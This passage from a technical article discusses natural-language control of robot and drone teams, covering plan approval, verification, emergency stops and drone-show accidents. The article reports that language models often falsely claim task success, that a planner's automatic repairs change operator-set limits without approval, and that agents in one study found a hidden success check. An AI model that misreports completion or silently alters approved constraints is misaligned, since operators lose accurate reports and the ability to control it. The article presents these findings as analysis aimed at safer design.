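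One way to find such choices is to have two experienced people translate the same command into the same format without consulting each other. The translation is routine where their versions agree, but if one enters three metres for "well away" and the other enters eight, whoever fills in that field is exercising control. Restricting a model to translation limits its access to the machines, but it limits the model's influence over the mission only if a person confirms the fields that the command left open.

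Some defence officials had a similar worry, according to the Los Angeles Times, and wanted generative AI to be limited to translation. Several people also feared using it to turn speech into operational decisions with no human in the loop.

Anthropic's own bid, which the Pentagon didn't select, set different limits on AI. Its AI model, Claude, would have translated the commander's intent and also coordinated the drones, a person familiar with the bid told Bloomberg, as NDTV reports. The bid didn't use AI for autonomous targeting or weapons decisions, and a human could monitor the system and stop it. The right to stop the system is a weaker protection than those exclusions, because it depends on a radio link that an enemy would try to jam.

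### Two systems that wait for confirmation

In October 2026, Russian developers presented a system that, by their account, requires approval of the whole plan. CNews' *В России создано ПО для голосового управления группой БПЛА* repeats their description from the news agency TASS. The operator speaks or types a task for a group of ground robots or drones. The software checks whether the machines can carry it out, divides the mission among them and waits for manual confirmation. The operator can then follow the machines, end the task or set new goals.

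Миронов (2026), in *В России создали систему управления роем дронов с помощью голоса*, a report for the state news site Vesti, says the voice-control system for drone swarms was presented at a drone congress in St Petersburg and credits it to the research centre Ushkuinik. CNews attributes it to an unnamed St Petersburg company. Neither report gives test results. The operator confirms the mission after the software has divided it among the drones, which is a sensible order, but confirmation is only useful if the screen shows what each drone will do.

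The American company Scout AI (2026) makes a similar claim about its own orchestrator, Fury. In a press release about a demonstration with a ground vehicle and several drones, the company says Fury drafts a plan and carries it out only after the commander approves it. Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Swarm control* adds that Fury writes JSON instructions for each vehicle's own software and adjusts the plan during the mission.

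TechSpot, drawing on reporting by the magazine Wired, describes a Fury demonstration with explosives. After someone entered the command, a large model delegated the mission to smaller models on the vehicles. An off-road vehicle released drones, and one of them blew up an unarmed truck without real-time human intervention. VPK.name, a Russian site, also says the AI divides the work without human participation and doesn't mention approval.

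These accounts are compatible if a commander approves the plan once and then leaves the machines alone, but later adjustments create a difficulty. Suppose the approved plan names a truck at a crossroads and the truck drives off. The approval may cover a new route to the same truck, but it does not cover a different truck. A company that claims human approval should specify which changes require new approval.

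### How much speed is worth

One strong military argument for spoken commands is that soldiers in combat want their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings. Breaking Defense makes this point and adds that most people talk faster than they type. Today, a drone needs at least one trained pilot for all but the most basic tasks. If one ordinary soldier could direct ten drones with a sentence, far fewer people would be needed.

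Speech itself saves less time. At 150 words a minute, an operator speaks the 17 words of the pallet command in about 7 seconds, while typing them at 40 words a minute takes about 26. The 19 seconds saved are about half the time needed to read the plan for three carriers, and a misheard "two" can cancel the saving. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* calls it uncertain whether voice makes command faster or just adds another layer to the interface, and notes that military swarming is not yet dependable.

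Skipping approval would save more time. At 36 seconds a plan and 40 plans a shift, the warehouse would gain 24 minutes. That might be reason enough when empty carriers are returning to their bays, where a wrong plan only wastes a short drive, but it is a poor reason when a loaded carrier is near people. In combat, waiting for approval can also get people killed, for example when a drone is seconds from hitting soldiers. The argument for acting without approval is strongest in that kind of defence and much weaker for an attack planned minutes ahead, when a person has time to look at the target.

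### What the American rules require

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every strike. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use in the field.

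It can be hard to tell from outside whether a system is semi-autonomous or autonomous. Breaking Defense describes a military test in January 2026 in which one drone led three others against three simulated tanks. The narrator of the official video said the leader drone would identify what to hit, but Auterion, which supplied the software, said a human operator had designated the targets. The test was closer to the autonomous category by the narrator's account and closer to the semi-autonomous one by Auterion's.

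Part 107, the basic American rule for small civilian drones outdoors, is stricter about how many drones one person may fly. One person may not pilot more than one drone at a time without a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration, so a drone show with a single pilot needs a waiver. In August 2025, the agency proposed separate rules, Part 108, for flights beyond the operator's sight, in which people would mostly supervise automated flight instead of steering. Companies should check both sets of rules for later amendments before relying on them. Neither set covers carriers on a warehouse floor, which come under machinery law and safety standards.

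## Following a command through execution to the success report

After the operator approves the plan, R1 and R3 set off, and a few minutes later the screen shows "Done". In between, several programs may have changed an assignment or a destination, and each may use a different test for "done". Tuzov and colleagues, at Innopolis University in Russia, followed commands to twenty simulated robots from the operator's sentence to the final report and looked for places where the two no longer matched.

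In the three-level system, the plan can still change after the language model writes it. Fixed rules first correct it, for example by moving a goal that another robot already occupies. The software then combines movements that can happen at the same time into one request for the path finder. If it finds an idle action while combining them, it replaces that whole part of the plan with the idle action, so a stray "stay idle" next to two carrying tasks could cancel both.

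The system tests only part of each of the four questions about format, meaning, geometry and completion:

| Question | What the system tests | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the format valid? | Kinds of action and their fields | Everything about the mission |
| Is the meaning right? | A few rules, such as one carrier per pickup | Most of what the operator asked for |
| Is the geometry feasible? | A path for the robot or formation leader, using an approximate outline | The full shape of a formation as it turns |
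| Is the task complete? | Robot positions, five times a second | Collisions, and whether a robot carried anything |

The software counts a visit as complete once a single position reading puts a robot within 1.5 metres of the target, so a robot that only drives through the zone also passes. For a carrying task, it records the first robot it detects in the pickup zone and waits until that same robot appears in the drop-off zone.

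### Forty-four commands without any robots

Tuzov and colleagues first tested the language models offline, with no robots moving. They wrote 44 cases, including parallel tasks, formations and commands that the model should pass back to a person, and scored five answers per case from each model. A program checked the format of each plan and some of the case's requirements. The researchers ran most models twice, once with free text and once with a forced schema, a setting meant to restrict the model's output to the required format. The table gives the share of the 220 answers that passed:

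| Model | Where it ran | Free text | Forced schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | Local | 70.0% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Local | 71.4% | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Local | 75.0% | 75.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Local | 78.6% | – |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | Local | 87.3% | 19.1% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | Hosted | 90.5% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Hosted | 89.5% | 80.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Hosted | 91.4% | 88.6% |
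| Qwen 3.5-397B | Hosted | 93.2% | 95.0% |

Forcing answers to follow a schema, which should rule out badly formatted ones, helped the smallest model but cut the local 9B model's passes sharply, to 42, all from ten of the 44 cases. The study doesn't establish why. The hosted copy of the same model lost much less, which suggests that the software serving the model matters, though the two set-ups also had different output limits. Designers should therefore test the exact combination of model, server and schema they plan to use.

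Whether a retry is worthwhile depends on the model. Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3 12B passed about equally often, but Qwen passed 41 of the 44 cases at least once in five attempts, and Gemma only 32. Gemma passed those 32 cases almost every time and failed the other 12 every time. After a failure, a second attempt would often succeed with Qwen but hardly ever with Gemma, unless the prompt changed.

Of the 259 failed free-text answers from the local models, 82 had faults in formation details and 81 in the structure of the plan. Another 34 failed a check on the goals, and 34 weren't readable JSON.

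A wrong plan can still pass. In one case, the command named the robots and the coordinates they should go to, but the program checked only the robots and whether there were enough distinct goals. A plan that sent the right robots to the wrong places would have passed. In another case, the program checked the number of steps and whether there was an idle action, but not the journeys that the command had asked for. The pass rates therefore don't show how many of these plans would have completed their missions.

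### Four failures, from command to outcome

The simulations provide better evidence about meaning because the researchers could compare the command with what the robots did. In their example of a duplicate pickup, the command "Move cargo from Security to Admin" needs one carrier, but the plan sends two robots to Security. A rule added during the project keeps the robot that continues to the drop-off and removes the other. The rule made this correction in two runs, but the saved plans contain only the corrected version, so a counter is the only remaining sign of the model's mistake.

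If the extra robot enters the pickup zone first and stays there, the completion test waits for the wrong robot, and the task remains open even after the other one has delivered the cargo. This may explain why two early runs stalled with four of five tasks complete, although three other runs with an extra carrier finished normally.

When two carriers had the same drop-off point, the correction moved the destinations apart and kept the same robots. Both new goals stayed inside the original zone, which has a radius of 1.5 metres, and the completion test still used that zone. This is sensible because it prevents a rule that moves a goal from also changing the standard for success. A shift of 75 centimetres makes no difference if the command only requires the pallet to be somewhere on the dock, but it might if a forklift driver expects it in front of a particular door.

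In the third failure, a column was requested, but the robots formed a line side by side. The validator accepted the plan, and the status data showed a stable formation 6.5 seconds after it became active, with no breaks. Neither check compared the plan with the word "column". The first visible problem came at the next move, when the path finder could find no route for the leader with its enlarged outline. In a more open area, the robots might have driven off in the wrong formation.

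In the fourth case, the path-finding component reported "All agents arrived" while robot 0, which the operator had asked for, was still at its starting position. A replan had removed robot 0 from the list used to check arrival, so the message was correct for the robots still on the list even though the command had not been completed. The final chat record marked the mission as unsuccessful, so the error did not spread beyond the path-finding component. But a screen that repeated the component's message would have misled the operator.

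In the same run, the path finder replaced a blocked goal with a free cell nearby, and robot 3 ended up 1.97 metres from its place in the formation, beyond the 0.5-metre limit. The formation software stopped, but the program in charge of the plan detected this only when the step timed out.

### Why 18 out of 18 is not a success rate

All 18 runs in the main series completed every task, but two of them were replacements for runs that hadn't. Tuzov and colleagues originally ran one mission five times with the 397B model. Three runs finished, and two stalled after completing four of the five tasks. The researchers then added the rule against extra carriers and replaced the stalled runs with two new ones, both successful. They disclose this and state that the series doesn't estimate a completion rate.

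Counting the two stalled runs instead of their repeats gives 16 out of 18. Five of the 18 runs followed a fixed script without a language model, so the count for runs that used one is 11 out of 13. That isn't a proper rate, because the model, hosting and software version varied, and 13 runs are too few to support a claim about reliability. All 18 runs used code with unsaved changes, so nobody can reconstruct exactly what was tested.

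The scripted runs finished the shorter mission in an average of 204 simulated seconds, compared with 252 for the 9B model and 260 for the 397B model. The script used fixed assignments, so part of the difference may come from which robots did the work. Only nine or ten of the twenty simulated robots moved at least half a metre in each run, so the coordination problem was smaller than it would be with all twenty moving.

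### A model that supervises the flight

None of the 13 language-model runs used the system's functions for repairing a plan during execution, so the study can't show how well such repairs work. Repair is central to *UAVGENT* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a control system for drone teams. Its three layers work at different speeds. A person gives an occasional command. At regular intervals, a language model compares the drones' current positions with that command and, if they don't match, writes new reference positions. Between these checks, each drone steers without the language model, using only the positions of nearby drones and targets.

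The steering rule gives drone i the velocity

$$u_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \big[(p_j - p_i) - (p_j^r - p_i^r)\big]$$

Here p is an actual position, p^r is a reference position, and N_i contains the drones and targets within range. The rule compares the actual offset to each neighbour with the planned one. If a neighbour should be two metres east but is three metres east, the drone flies east at one metre per second. The formula has no separate term to prevent collisions, so avoiding them depends on the reference positions being far enough apart and the drones staying close to them.

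Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the drones can stray from their references. If their combined error is E₀ just after a check, then t seconds later it is at most

$$E_0\,e^{-\lambda t} + \frac{\nu}{\lambda}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\right)$$

where λ depends on how well the drones are connected as neighbours, and ν limits the combined effect of wind and of moving references. Suppose λ is 0.5 per second and ν is 0.2 metres per second. An error of 2 metres then shrinks to at most 0.62 metres after four seconds. With more time, the limit approaches 0.4 metres but never falls below it.

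The proof assumes that the drones keep the same neighbours between checks and that each connected group includes a target. More importantly, it covers only how closely the drones follow the references the language model writes, so it would still hold if the model wrote a reference for the wrong car. A related result covers how far the drones are from the formation the operator wanted, but it assumes a limit on the language model's error, and the paper doesn't measure that error.

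### When a repair changes the command

The evidence for UAVGENT is six simulated scenarios (three car chases and three searches), with no success rates. In one chase, the officer commands 24 drones to form a grid and follow a group of three cars. When the cars split up, the steering layer sends each drone after a nearby car, leaving the groups unequal and their grids distorted. At the next check, the language model detects this, evens out the groups and writes a clean grid for each car.

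The reported command doesn't mention equal groups, so the repair may not be as successful as it looks. The system's prompt for interpreting commands permits an even split only when the user explicitly asks for one. The officer might have preferred to put most of the drones on the car with the main suspect. Once the cars separated, "follow the group" no longer had an obvious meaning, so the software had to choose one, and it did so without asking the officer or requiring confirmation.

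In one of the searches, eight drones look for a missing person inside an area the operator has specified. When they don't find anyone, "automatic correction" enlarges the area. This may well be what a rescuer wants, but it changes a limit the operator set. If the operator had drawn the boundary to keep the drones away from a helicopter route, enlarging the area would be dangerous. The prompt for the automatic check covers the shape, separation and rough symmetry of the formation, but not limits the operator has set. It also requires a short reason for each correction, which would be useful in a record of changes.

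A warehouse system could make the same mistake with "stay well away from the gate". Suppose the operator approved a minimum distance of three metres from the north gate, but boxes block R3's aisle and the only other route passes two metres from the gate. A model instructed to "complete the mission" could reduce the minimum distance, and the pallet would arrive on time. The operator's earlier approval doesn't cover that change, so the software should request approval again before R3 sets off.

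*MoMaStage* (2026), on robots that move through buildings and handle objects, adds a useful requirement that every repaired sequence of actions pass the same verification as the original plan. In the warehouse, this would catch the shorter distance, as long as the check still used the approved rule and the repair couldn't change that rule.

### Checking each step with a camera

Repairs can also start from images of the work. *A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent Framework for Robust Multi-Robot Manipulation* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026), presented at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems, describes a system for robot arms and a mobile robot. A language model acting as the planning agent divides the command among the robots. Each robot has a manipulation agent that turns that robot's share of the command into movements. After each small operation, a verification agent compares images from before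 and after to decide whether the operation worked.

If a gripper drops a cup, the verification agent writes a correction for that robot and the others carry on. If the object is out of the robot's reach, the planning agent divides the work again and may send another robot. This can change which robots take part, so the new plan must keep to any robots, or number of robots, that the operator specified. For example, if the operator asked for two carriers, sending R2 to help R1 and R3 would violate the command even if it got the pallets to the dock sooner.

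The researchers tested the system on real robots, with and without the verification agent:

| Task | Robots | With verification | Without verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 1 | 14 of 20 | 6 of 10 |
| Tidying a table | 1 | 11 of 20 | 3 of 10 |
| Putting an object in a drawer | 1 | 14 of 20 | 7 of 10 |
| Bringing a bowl and pouring water | 2 | 11 of 20 | 3 of 10 |
| Putting a basket on a shelf | 2 | 12 of 20 | 7 of 10 |
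| Preparing food | 3 | 10 of 20 | 3 of 10 |

Overall, the full system completed 60% of its runs, compared with 48% without verification. The gain came from tidying, pouring and preparing food, whose many operations give small errors more chances to accumulate. Verification made no difference on the drawer task, and the basket task went slightly better without it. With ten runs per task, some of these differences are probably due to chance. In about 60% of the full system's 48 failures, the model had chosen the wrong point on an object to grasp or move, an error that verification can detect afterwards but not prevent.

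In a further test, people deliberately interfered by moving objects, undoing finished work or putting something out of reach. The system detected 90% to 100% of the resulting failures, depending on the task, and always produced a valid new plan, but it completed the tasks less often. The percentages for the basket task are consistent with ten runs, in which the system detected the problem nine times, physically recovered eight times and finished the task only four times. Robots that recover from one failure can still fail again, and some failures, such as a collapsed stack of blocks, are hard to undo. The interference was also fairly conspicuous, so detection rates may be lower for subtle errors, such as a pallet with the wrong label.

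### What a robot's status report leaves out

In *LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, Borate, Rai B and colleagues (2025) tested replanning on real robots after an unexpected event. A robot dog was carrying an object to a set place when someone knocked the object off. The system interrupted a wheeled robot with an arm, had the dog sit down so that the arm could reach its back, and then let both robots resume their original jobs. It succeeded in nine of ten trials. In another test, a ball fell outside a box that three robots were carrying. None of them could pick it up, so the system asked a person to do it. All five trials succeeded.

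Each robot in this system reports a task as completed, in progress or interrupted, and replanning reconsiders only tasks that aren't marked completed. The wheeled robot could return to its first job because the system had recorded that job as interrupted. But a robot may set its status "through sensor feedback or open-loop logic", and with open-loop logic it can report success after performing the movement, without checking the result. If R1 lowers its forks and reports completion while the pallet tips over, later replanning will skip the task and the pallet will stay where it fell.

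The same problem can arise when a person helps the robot. Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* that a plan can become outdated if someone fixes a problem without reporting the fix to the language model. In their system, a remote operator takes control of the robot, resolves the failure and describes the outcome in ordinary language, and the model then updates the plan.

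### "Done" is often wrong

Current models often report success when they have failed. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on 30 simulated manipulation tasks and compared the models' final claims with what had happened in the simulation. It found that 26.0% of Claude's completion claims and 21.8% of GPT's were false. Of the failed attempts, 82.1% with Claude and 70.9% with GPT ended in a claim of success. The tests didn't involve robot teams, so the rates may not carry over to the warehouse, but a team's report usually depends on reports from individual robots.

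Other tests give very different rates. In *RoboARCade* (2026), between 33% and 63% of the episodes that a model ended as complete were unsolved. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra claimed success in only three of its 20 failed attempts (15.0%), a sample too small to give more than a rough rate. Two systems with Claude Opus models did so in 34.2% and 26.8% of theirs. The tasks also differ, and *CodeActionBench* instructs its agents to finish with an explicit statement of success or failure, which may encourage them to admit failure. Measuring a particular system's false-claim rate is therefore better than relying on one from a benchmark.

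Many of the false claims of success in *RUIBench* were avoidable. Claude made 69.7% of its false claims without checking the scene again, and GPT made 92.1%. When Bai and colleagues gave the final images to a separate judge, it recognised 70.2% of Claude's false claims and 80.9% of GPT's, even though the images contained nothing new. For GPT, the judge was the same model with a fresh prompt. A separate judge should therefore help, but the test covered only false claims, so it doesn't show how many true ones the judge would reject.

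Checking individual actions was less effective. Software that tested whether each grasp and placement had worked reduced the share of failures reported as successes from 87.5% to 81.2%, and to 75.0% when the robot also retried failed actions. But only two of 32 retries recovered a failed grasp, and the retries didn't raise the overall success rate. A success report needs a check of the whole command as well as each step, because R1 can pick up P3, drive safely and put it down in the right place while P2 is still missing from the dock.

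A model can also complete a task without reporting it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) describes a test in which InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but never reported it in 201 of them. It mostly kept moving around instead. A carrier that kept moving after delivering a pallet could block the dock, and a robot that keeps acting may undo its own work.

Separate checking software also makes errors. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) distinguishes between passing a run that didn't fulfil the instruction and failing one that did. The completion test at Innopolis could make both mistakes, by accepting a robot that only drove through a zone or by waiting for the wrong carrier. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), models that judge runs from images also tend to lean towards reporting success. The paper recommends publishing the rate of false completion claims. It also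 recommends keeping the checker out of the agent's reach, because in one study agents found a hidden success check within a single session.

### A record of the request and the result

Tuzov and colleagues recommend reporting separately which robots the operator requested, which ones the plan included, which ones it skipped and which ones arrived, along with the goals actually used. For the pallet command, suppose boxes block R3's aisle after departure and the software removes R3 from the plan. The record might look like this:

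| Entry | Content | Who set or changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | Two carriers, P1 and P2 to the dock, at least 3 m from the north gate | Operator |
| Planned | R1 takes P1, R3 takes P2 | Language model; operator approved at 10:09 |
| Skipped | R3, because boxes block aisle 3 | Replanning software at 10:14; no approval |
| Arrived | R1, at 10:16; R4's photo shows the label of P1 | Position sensor and camera check |
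| Original goals | The same point on the dock for both pallets | Language model |
| Effective goals | 75 cm to either side of that point | Drop-off rule at 10:08; operator approved at 10:09 |
| Restriction | Still 3 m; closest approach 3.4 m | No change |
| Result | Incomplete: P2 is still in aisle 3 | Comparison with the first row |

The first row should keep the request as the operator made it. If the operator asked for "two carriers", the software can replace R3 with R2, but it can't if the operator asked for "R1 and R3". If the record stored only the robots the model chose, the model's choice would look like the operator's requirement.

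The software should add a new row for each change and never overwrite an old one. At Innopolis, overwriting is what hid the extra carriers in two of the saved plans. *Agentic Scaling of Embodied Tasks in Simulation for Synthetic Data Collection* (2026) applies this principle to simulated tasks. If someone repairs a task, the system saves a new version, and the earlier attempt keeps its original criteria. The paper defines success for a recorded run ρ of a task τ as

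$$S(\rho;\tau) = \mathbb{I}\big[G(\rho) \land C(\rho)\big]$$

S is 1 if the run reached the goal (G) and respected the constraints (C), and 0 otherwise. For the warehouse, G requires both pallets to be at the dock, and C requires every carrier to stay at least three metres from the gate throughout the run. A photo of the dock can confirm G, but checking C requires the recorded positions from the whole drive.

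The operator doesn't need to read all of this after every command. The screen can show a short message based on the comparison with the original request: "P1 is at the dock. P2 is still in aisle 3 because boxes blocked R3. Send R2 by another route?"

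## Moving from simulation to physical machines

In the record for the pallet command, R1 stayed 3.4 metres from the north gate, outside the three-metre limit. But that figure comes from R1's estimate of its own position, and a drift of half a metre could hide a breach. Simulators usually supply exact positions, so a system can pass every simulated test without this problem appearing.

Physical work can also fail when the plan is right. *A Hierarchical LLM-Based Framework for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Orchestration* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model assigns maintenance work in energy plants to several kinds of robot. In a simulated power plant, planning succeeded up to 91.7% of the time, and the robots completed 90% of the tasks on a distribution panel. If both rates applied to the same missions and the errors were independent, about 83% of missions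 would succeed. For commands that need long sequences of steps, planning succeeded 73.3% of the time, which would lower mission success to about 66%.

### How a misreading becomes a hazard

| What hardware adds | Command and misreading | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Position error | "Put it next to the charging point", read as 20 cm away | R1's position is half a metre off, and the pallet hits the charger |
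| Imperfect tracking | "Follow the edge of the dock", read as the edge itself, not a lane inside it | R1 strays 20 cm from its path and a wheel goes over the edge |
| Delay | "Slow down here", applied where R1 is when the software finishes processing | R1 passes the people at full speed and slows down after them |
| Lost messages | "No, the other gate" | R1 receives the correction, but R3 is behind a metal rack and still avoids the wrong gate |
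| Battery drain | "Wait by the fire door", read as having no time limit | R2 runs out of charge and blocks the door |
| Payload | "Hurry up", read as a higher speed everywhere | A tall load tips over in a bend |
| People | "Aisle 2 is clear", meaning clear of boxes | The software raises the speed limit, and someone steps out from between the racks |

For the payload, we can calculate when the misreading becomes dangerous. A load that doesn't slide starts to tip in a bend of radius r when

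$$\frac{v^2}{r} > g\,\frac{b}{h}$$

Here v is the speed, g is gravity (9.81 m/s²), b is half the width of the load and h is the height of its centre of gravity. If b is 0.4 metres and h is 1.2 metres, the limit is 3.27 m/s². In a bend with a radius of one metre, a carrier at 1.5 metres per second reaches 2.25 m/s² and the load stays upright. At 2 metres per second it reaches 4 m/s² and the load tips. An empty carrier could take the same bend at the higher speed, so a test without pallets wouldn't reveal the problem.

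### Why "stop" needs its own channel

CommandSwarm's speech model took about 4 seconds to transcribe and translate an utterance. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 6 metres in that time, before any planning starts. Suppose the language model then needs 3 seconds, the radio signal takes 0.2 seconds and the robot brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared. The braking distance is 1.5² / (2 × 0.5) = 2.25 metres.

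| Stage | Distance after a spoken "stop" | Distance after pressing a stop button |
|---|---|---|
| Speech processing, 4 s | 6 m | – |
| Language model, 3 s | 4.5 m | – |
| Signal to the robot, 0.2 s | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |
| Braking | 2.25 m | 2.25 m |
| Total | 13.05 m | 2.55 m |

A spoken stop command also fails if the software mishears it or the network is down. An emergency stop should therefore bypass the speech recogniser, the language model and the planner. In the warehouse, each carrier could have a stop button, and the operator could have a portable radio device that triggers the same stop. A small program on the robot that listens only for the word "stop" would also help, but noise could still make it miss the word.

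The signal from a radio stop button may not arrive. Engineers can instead have the device send a short "all is well" message many times a second, so that R1 brakes if it receives none for half a second. At 1.5 metres per second, R1 travels 0.75 metres before it starts to brake and 3 metres in total before it stops. The drawback is that a brief radio fault stops the robots when nothing else is wrong.

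Even a perfect stop button doesn't help when someone steps out two metres in front of R1, because no operator can react quickly enough. R1 needs a sensor that detects people and triggers the brakes directly. Even with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, R1 would need 2.55 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second, so it would have to drive at about 1.3 metres per second or less to stop within two metres. The speed limit near blind corners therefore has to be based on R1's braking performance and how far it can see, even when the operator tells it to hurry.

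### Stopping isn't always safe

A safe fallback state is one that a robot can reach without help and remain in without endangering anyone. For an empty carrier on a level floor, that usually means standing still with the brakes on. Other robots need something else:

| Robot | Risk if it simply stops | Better fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier with a tall load | The load slides or tips under hard braking | Brake at a rate the load can take, unless a person is in the way |
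| Carrier on a ramp | It rolls back if the brakes need power | Brakes that close when the power fails |
| Arm holding a heavy part | The gripper opens or the arm sags when the power goes off | Keep gripping and lower the part onto a support |
| Drone | It uses up its battery while hovering, or falls if the motors stop | Land on a free spot reserved for it |

Drones have no option without a drawback. The ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm*, from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, concerns a 2023 show over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne and describes four options for the drones:

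- Hold position. This needs power, and the batteries allowed about 26 minutes of hovering at most.
- Land directly below. Over the harbour, that meant landing in the water.
- Return to the launch site. This suits one drone or a small group, but sending back the whole swarm at once would probably cause many collisions, because the drones had no sensors for avoiding obstacles.
- Switch off the motors. The drone then falls uncontrolled.

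The right way to stop a drone depends on where it is, what is below it and how many other drones are in trouble. A language model shouldn't have to work this out while the drones are moving. Engineers can choose and test a fallback for each situation beforehand, so that the word "stop" or a button only triggers it. For a swarm, they also need to specify the order in which the drones come down, for example one layer at a time.

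### Seven missions outdoors

Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments*, took a language-model planner outdoors with a small wheeled robot and a drone. The researchers are at the University of Pennsylvania and the US Army Research Laboratory. Their system works as follows:

1. The operator describes the mission in ordinary language, for example "I heard of construction around the eastern roads. Can you check?"
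2. GPT-4o, running in the cloud, lists what to look for, such as cranes, excavators and barriers.
3. The drone flies over the area and builds a simple map of the roads and any objects on the list. It follows waypoints that people chose beforehand to keep it away from unsafe areas.
4. When the drone is within radio range of the ground robot, it sends over the map.
5. The language model plans the ground robot's next few actions on the map. Software rejects actions with invalid syntax or no passable route and returns the reason to the model.
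6. If the robot can't get through on a road that the map shows as open, the system deletes that connection and plans again.

The language model decides what the drone should look for and where the ground robot should go. It never steers the drone, and a conventional controller drives the ground robot.

Only two of the seven missions used the drone. In the other five, the ground robot worked alone with a map that the researchers had prepared from satellite images.

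| Mission | Robots | Distance driven | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check activity near the red houses | Ground | 1,200 m | 1 of 3 runs succeeded |
| Inspect the black vehicle at the end of the driveway | Ground | 231 m | 2 of 2 |
| Check whether the bridge is blocked | Ground | 265 m | 4 of 4 |
| Check for activity near the gate | Ground | 132 m | 1 of 1 |
| Find the car park 30 m east of the bridge | Ground | 450 m | 1 of 1 |
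| Look for construction near the eastern roads | Ground and drone | 765 m | Demonstration, 90% of the time without manual driving |
| Search for people | Ground and drone | 695 m | Demonstration, 93% of the time without manual driving |

Nine of the 11 ground-only runs succeeded, but the only mission longer than a kilometre succeeded once in three attempts. In one failed run, a gust blew leaves around the robot's laser scanner, and its position estimate drifted too far to recover. In the other, the robot lost its connection to the language model and couldn't plan any further.

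The second failure shows that the design could tolerate a lost connection between the drone and the ground robot, but not one between a robot and the planner. If the drone and the ground robot lost contact, the drone could search for the robot near its last known position, deliver the map and resume its flight. The map was small enough for this, at about 40 kilobytes after ten minutes. The researchers had set up extra radio relays for the planner, and they now want language models that run on the robots themselves. Until then, a robot needs a fallback for a lost connection, such as finishing the current step and waiting somewhere harmless.

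The instructions for one ground mission deliberately gave the black vehicle's location as the end of the driveway, when it was at the beginning. The robot found nothing at the end, drove back to the cars it had passed and checked their colour. That is sensible in a search, where the worst result is a photo of the wrong car. The same flexibility would send the wrong goods to the dock if R1 found no pallet in the aisle the operator had named and took a similar one from the next aisle.

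The best evidence for teamwork comes from a separate test in which the robots had to assess a mock chemical spill. With the drone's map, the ground robot succeeded in five of six runs. It failed all three runs without a map and succeeded in all three with a full satellite map. The drone helped a great deal, but mainly by supplying information that a good existing map would also provide. The system can run several ground robots but doesn't coordinate them, so these trials don't show how two carriers would share an aisle.

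In the two demonstrations, the operator intervened often, sending 21 instructions in 35 minutes and 19 in 40 minutes. Someone also had to take over driving when the robot met buses, trucks, potholes or kerbs it couldn't detect. The drone's map sometimes marked buildings as roads. Cladera and colleagues checked two data sets by hand and found that between 15% and 18% of the objects the drone reported were false detections. During the search for people, the ground robot correctly identified five, reported one who wasn't there and missed one in plain view of its camera. Missing a person is much more serious when the plan uses the same detections to decide whether an aisle is empty than when the robot is only looking.

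Wind, computing time and battery life also limited the robots. The drone leans in high wind, so an object's position on the map can be wrong by several metres. The drone's computer took 3 to 5 seconds to detect objects in each image. Both demonstrations lasted longer than either robot's reported battery life of roughly 30 minutes.

### The drone show in Orlando

On 21 December 2024, drones collided during a Christmas show over Lake Eola in Orlando, and one hit a child in the face and chest. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes three errors in the preparation for the flight, which involved about 500 drones of roughly one kilogram each:

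- The crew had not sent the drones the file with their final flight paths.
- The show's position was rotated by 7°, which put the boundary meant to contain the drones too close to the audience.
- That boundary was set to 5 metres, although the company's standard was 1 metre.

The child was seriously injured. According to FOX 35 Orlando's *Missing flight path file led to loss of control*, he was seven and his family said he needed heart surgery. The aviation regulator suspended the company's permission to fly drone shows while it investigated.

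The Orlando accident is relevant because a team commanded in natural language also has to get the approved plan onto every robot, though nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that a language model was involved. About five drones had trouble accepting their launch data, so the crew restarted the whole fleet shortly before the show. Afterwards, the screen showed green for all but two drones, which the crew removed, but a green status evidently didn't confirm that a drone had the right flight path.

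A simple check would probably have caught the missing file. Software can calculate a short fingerprint of the approved plan, have every drone return the fingerprint of its stored plan, and block the launch if any differ. The same check would stop R3 from setting off with yesterday's route while the operator's screen shows today's.

The rotation needs a different check, because a perfectly copied plan can still point the wrong way. A rotation of 7° moves a point 100 metres from the centre by

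$$2 \times 100 \times \sin(3.5°) \approx 12.2 \text{ metres}$$

Comparing the drones' measured positions on the ground with their planned starting positions could reveal an error of that size before take-off. To check the boundary, software only has to compare the setting with the company's standard and measure the distance to the audience on the map.

After the collisions, the pilot considered pausing the show but judged it safer to let the remaining drones finish, because of the steps needed to pause and the paths the drones would take home. They landed without further incident. The company proposed more time on site, a second senior person to verify each step before a show, and more training. A launch button that stays locked until the fingerprints match would protect better, because a second person can miss the same step under time pressure.

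### Wind and a "hold" command in Melbourne

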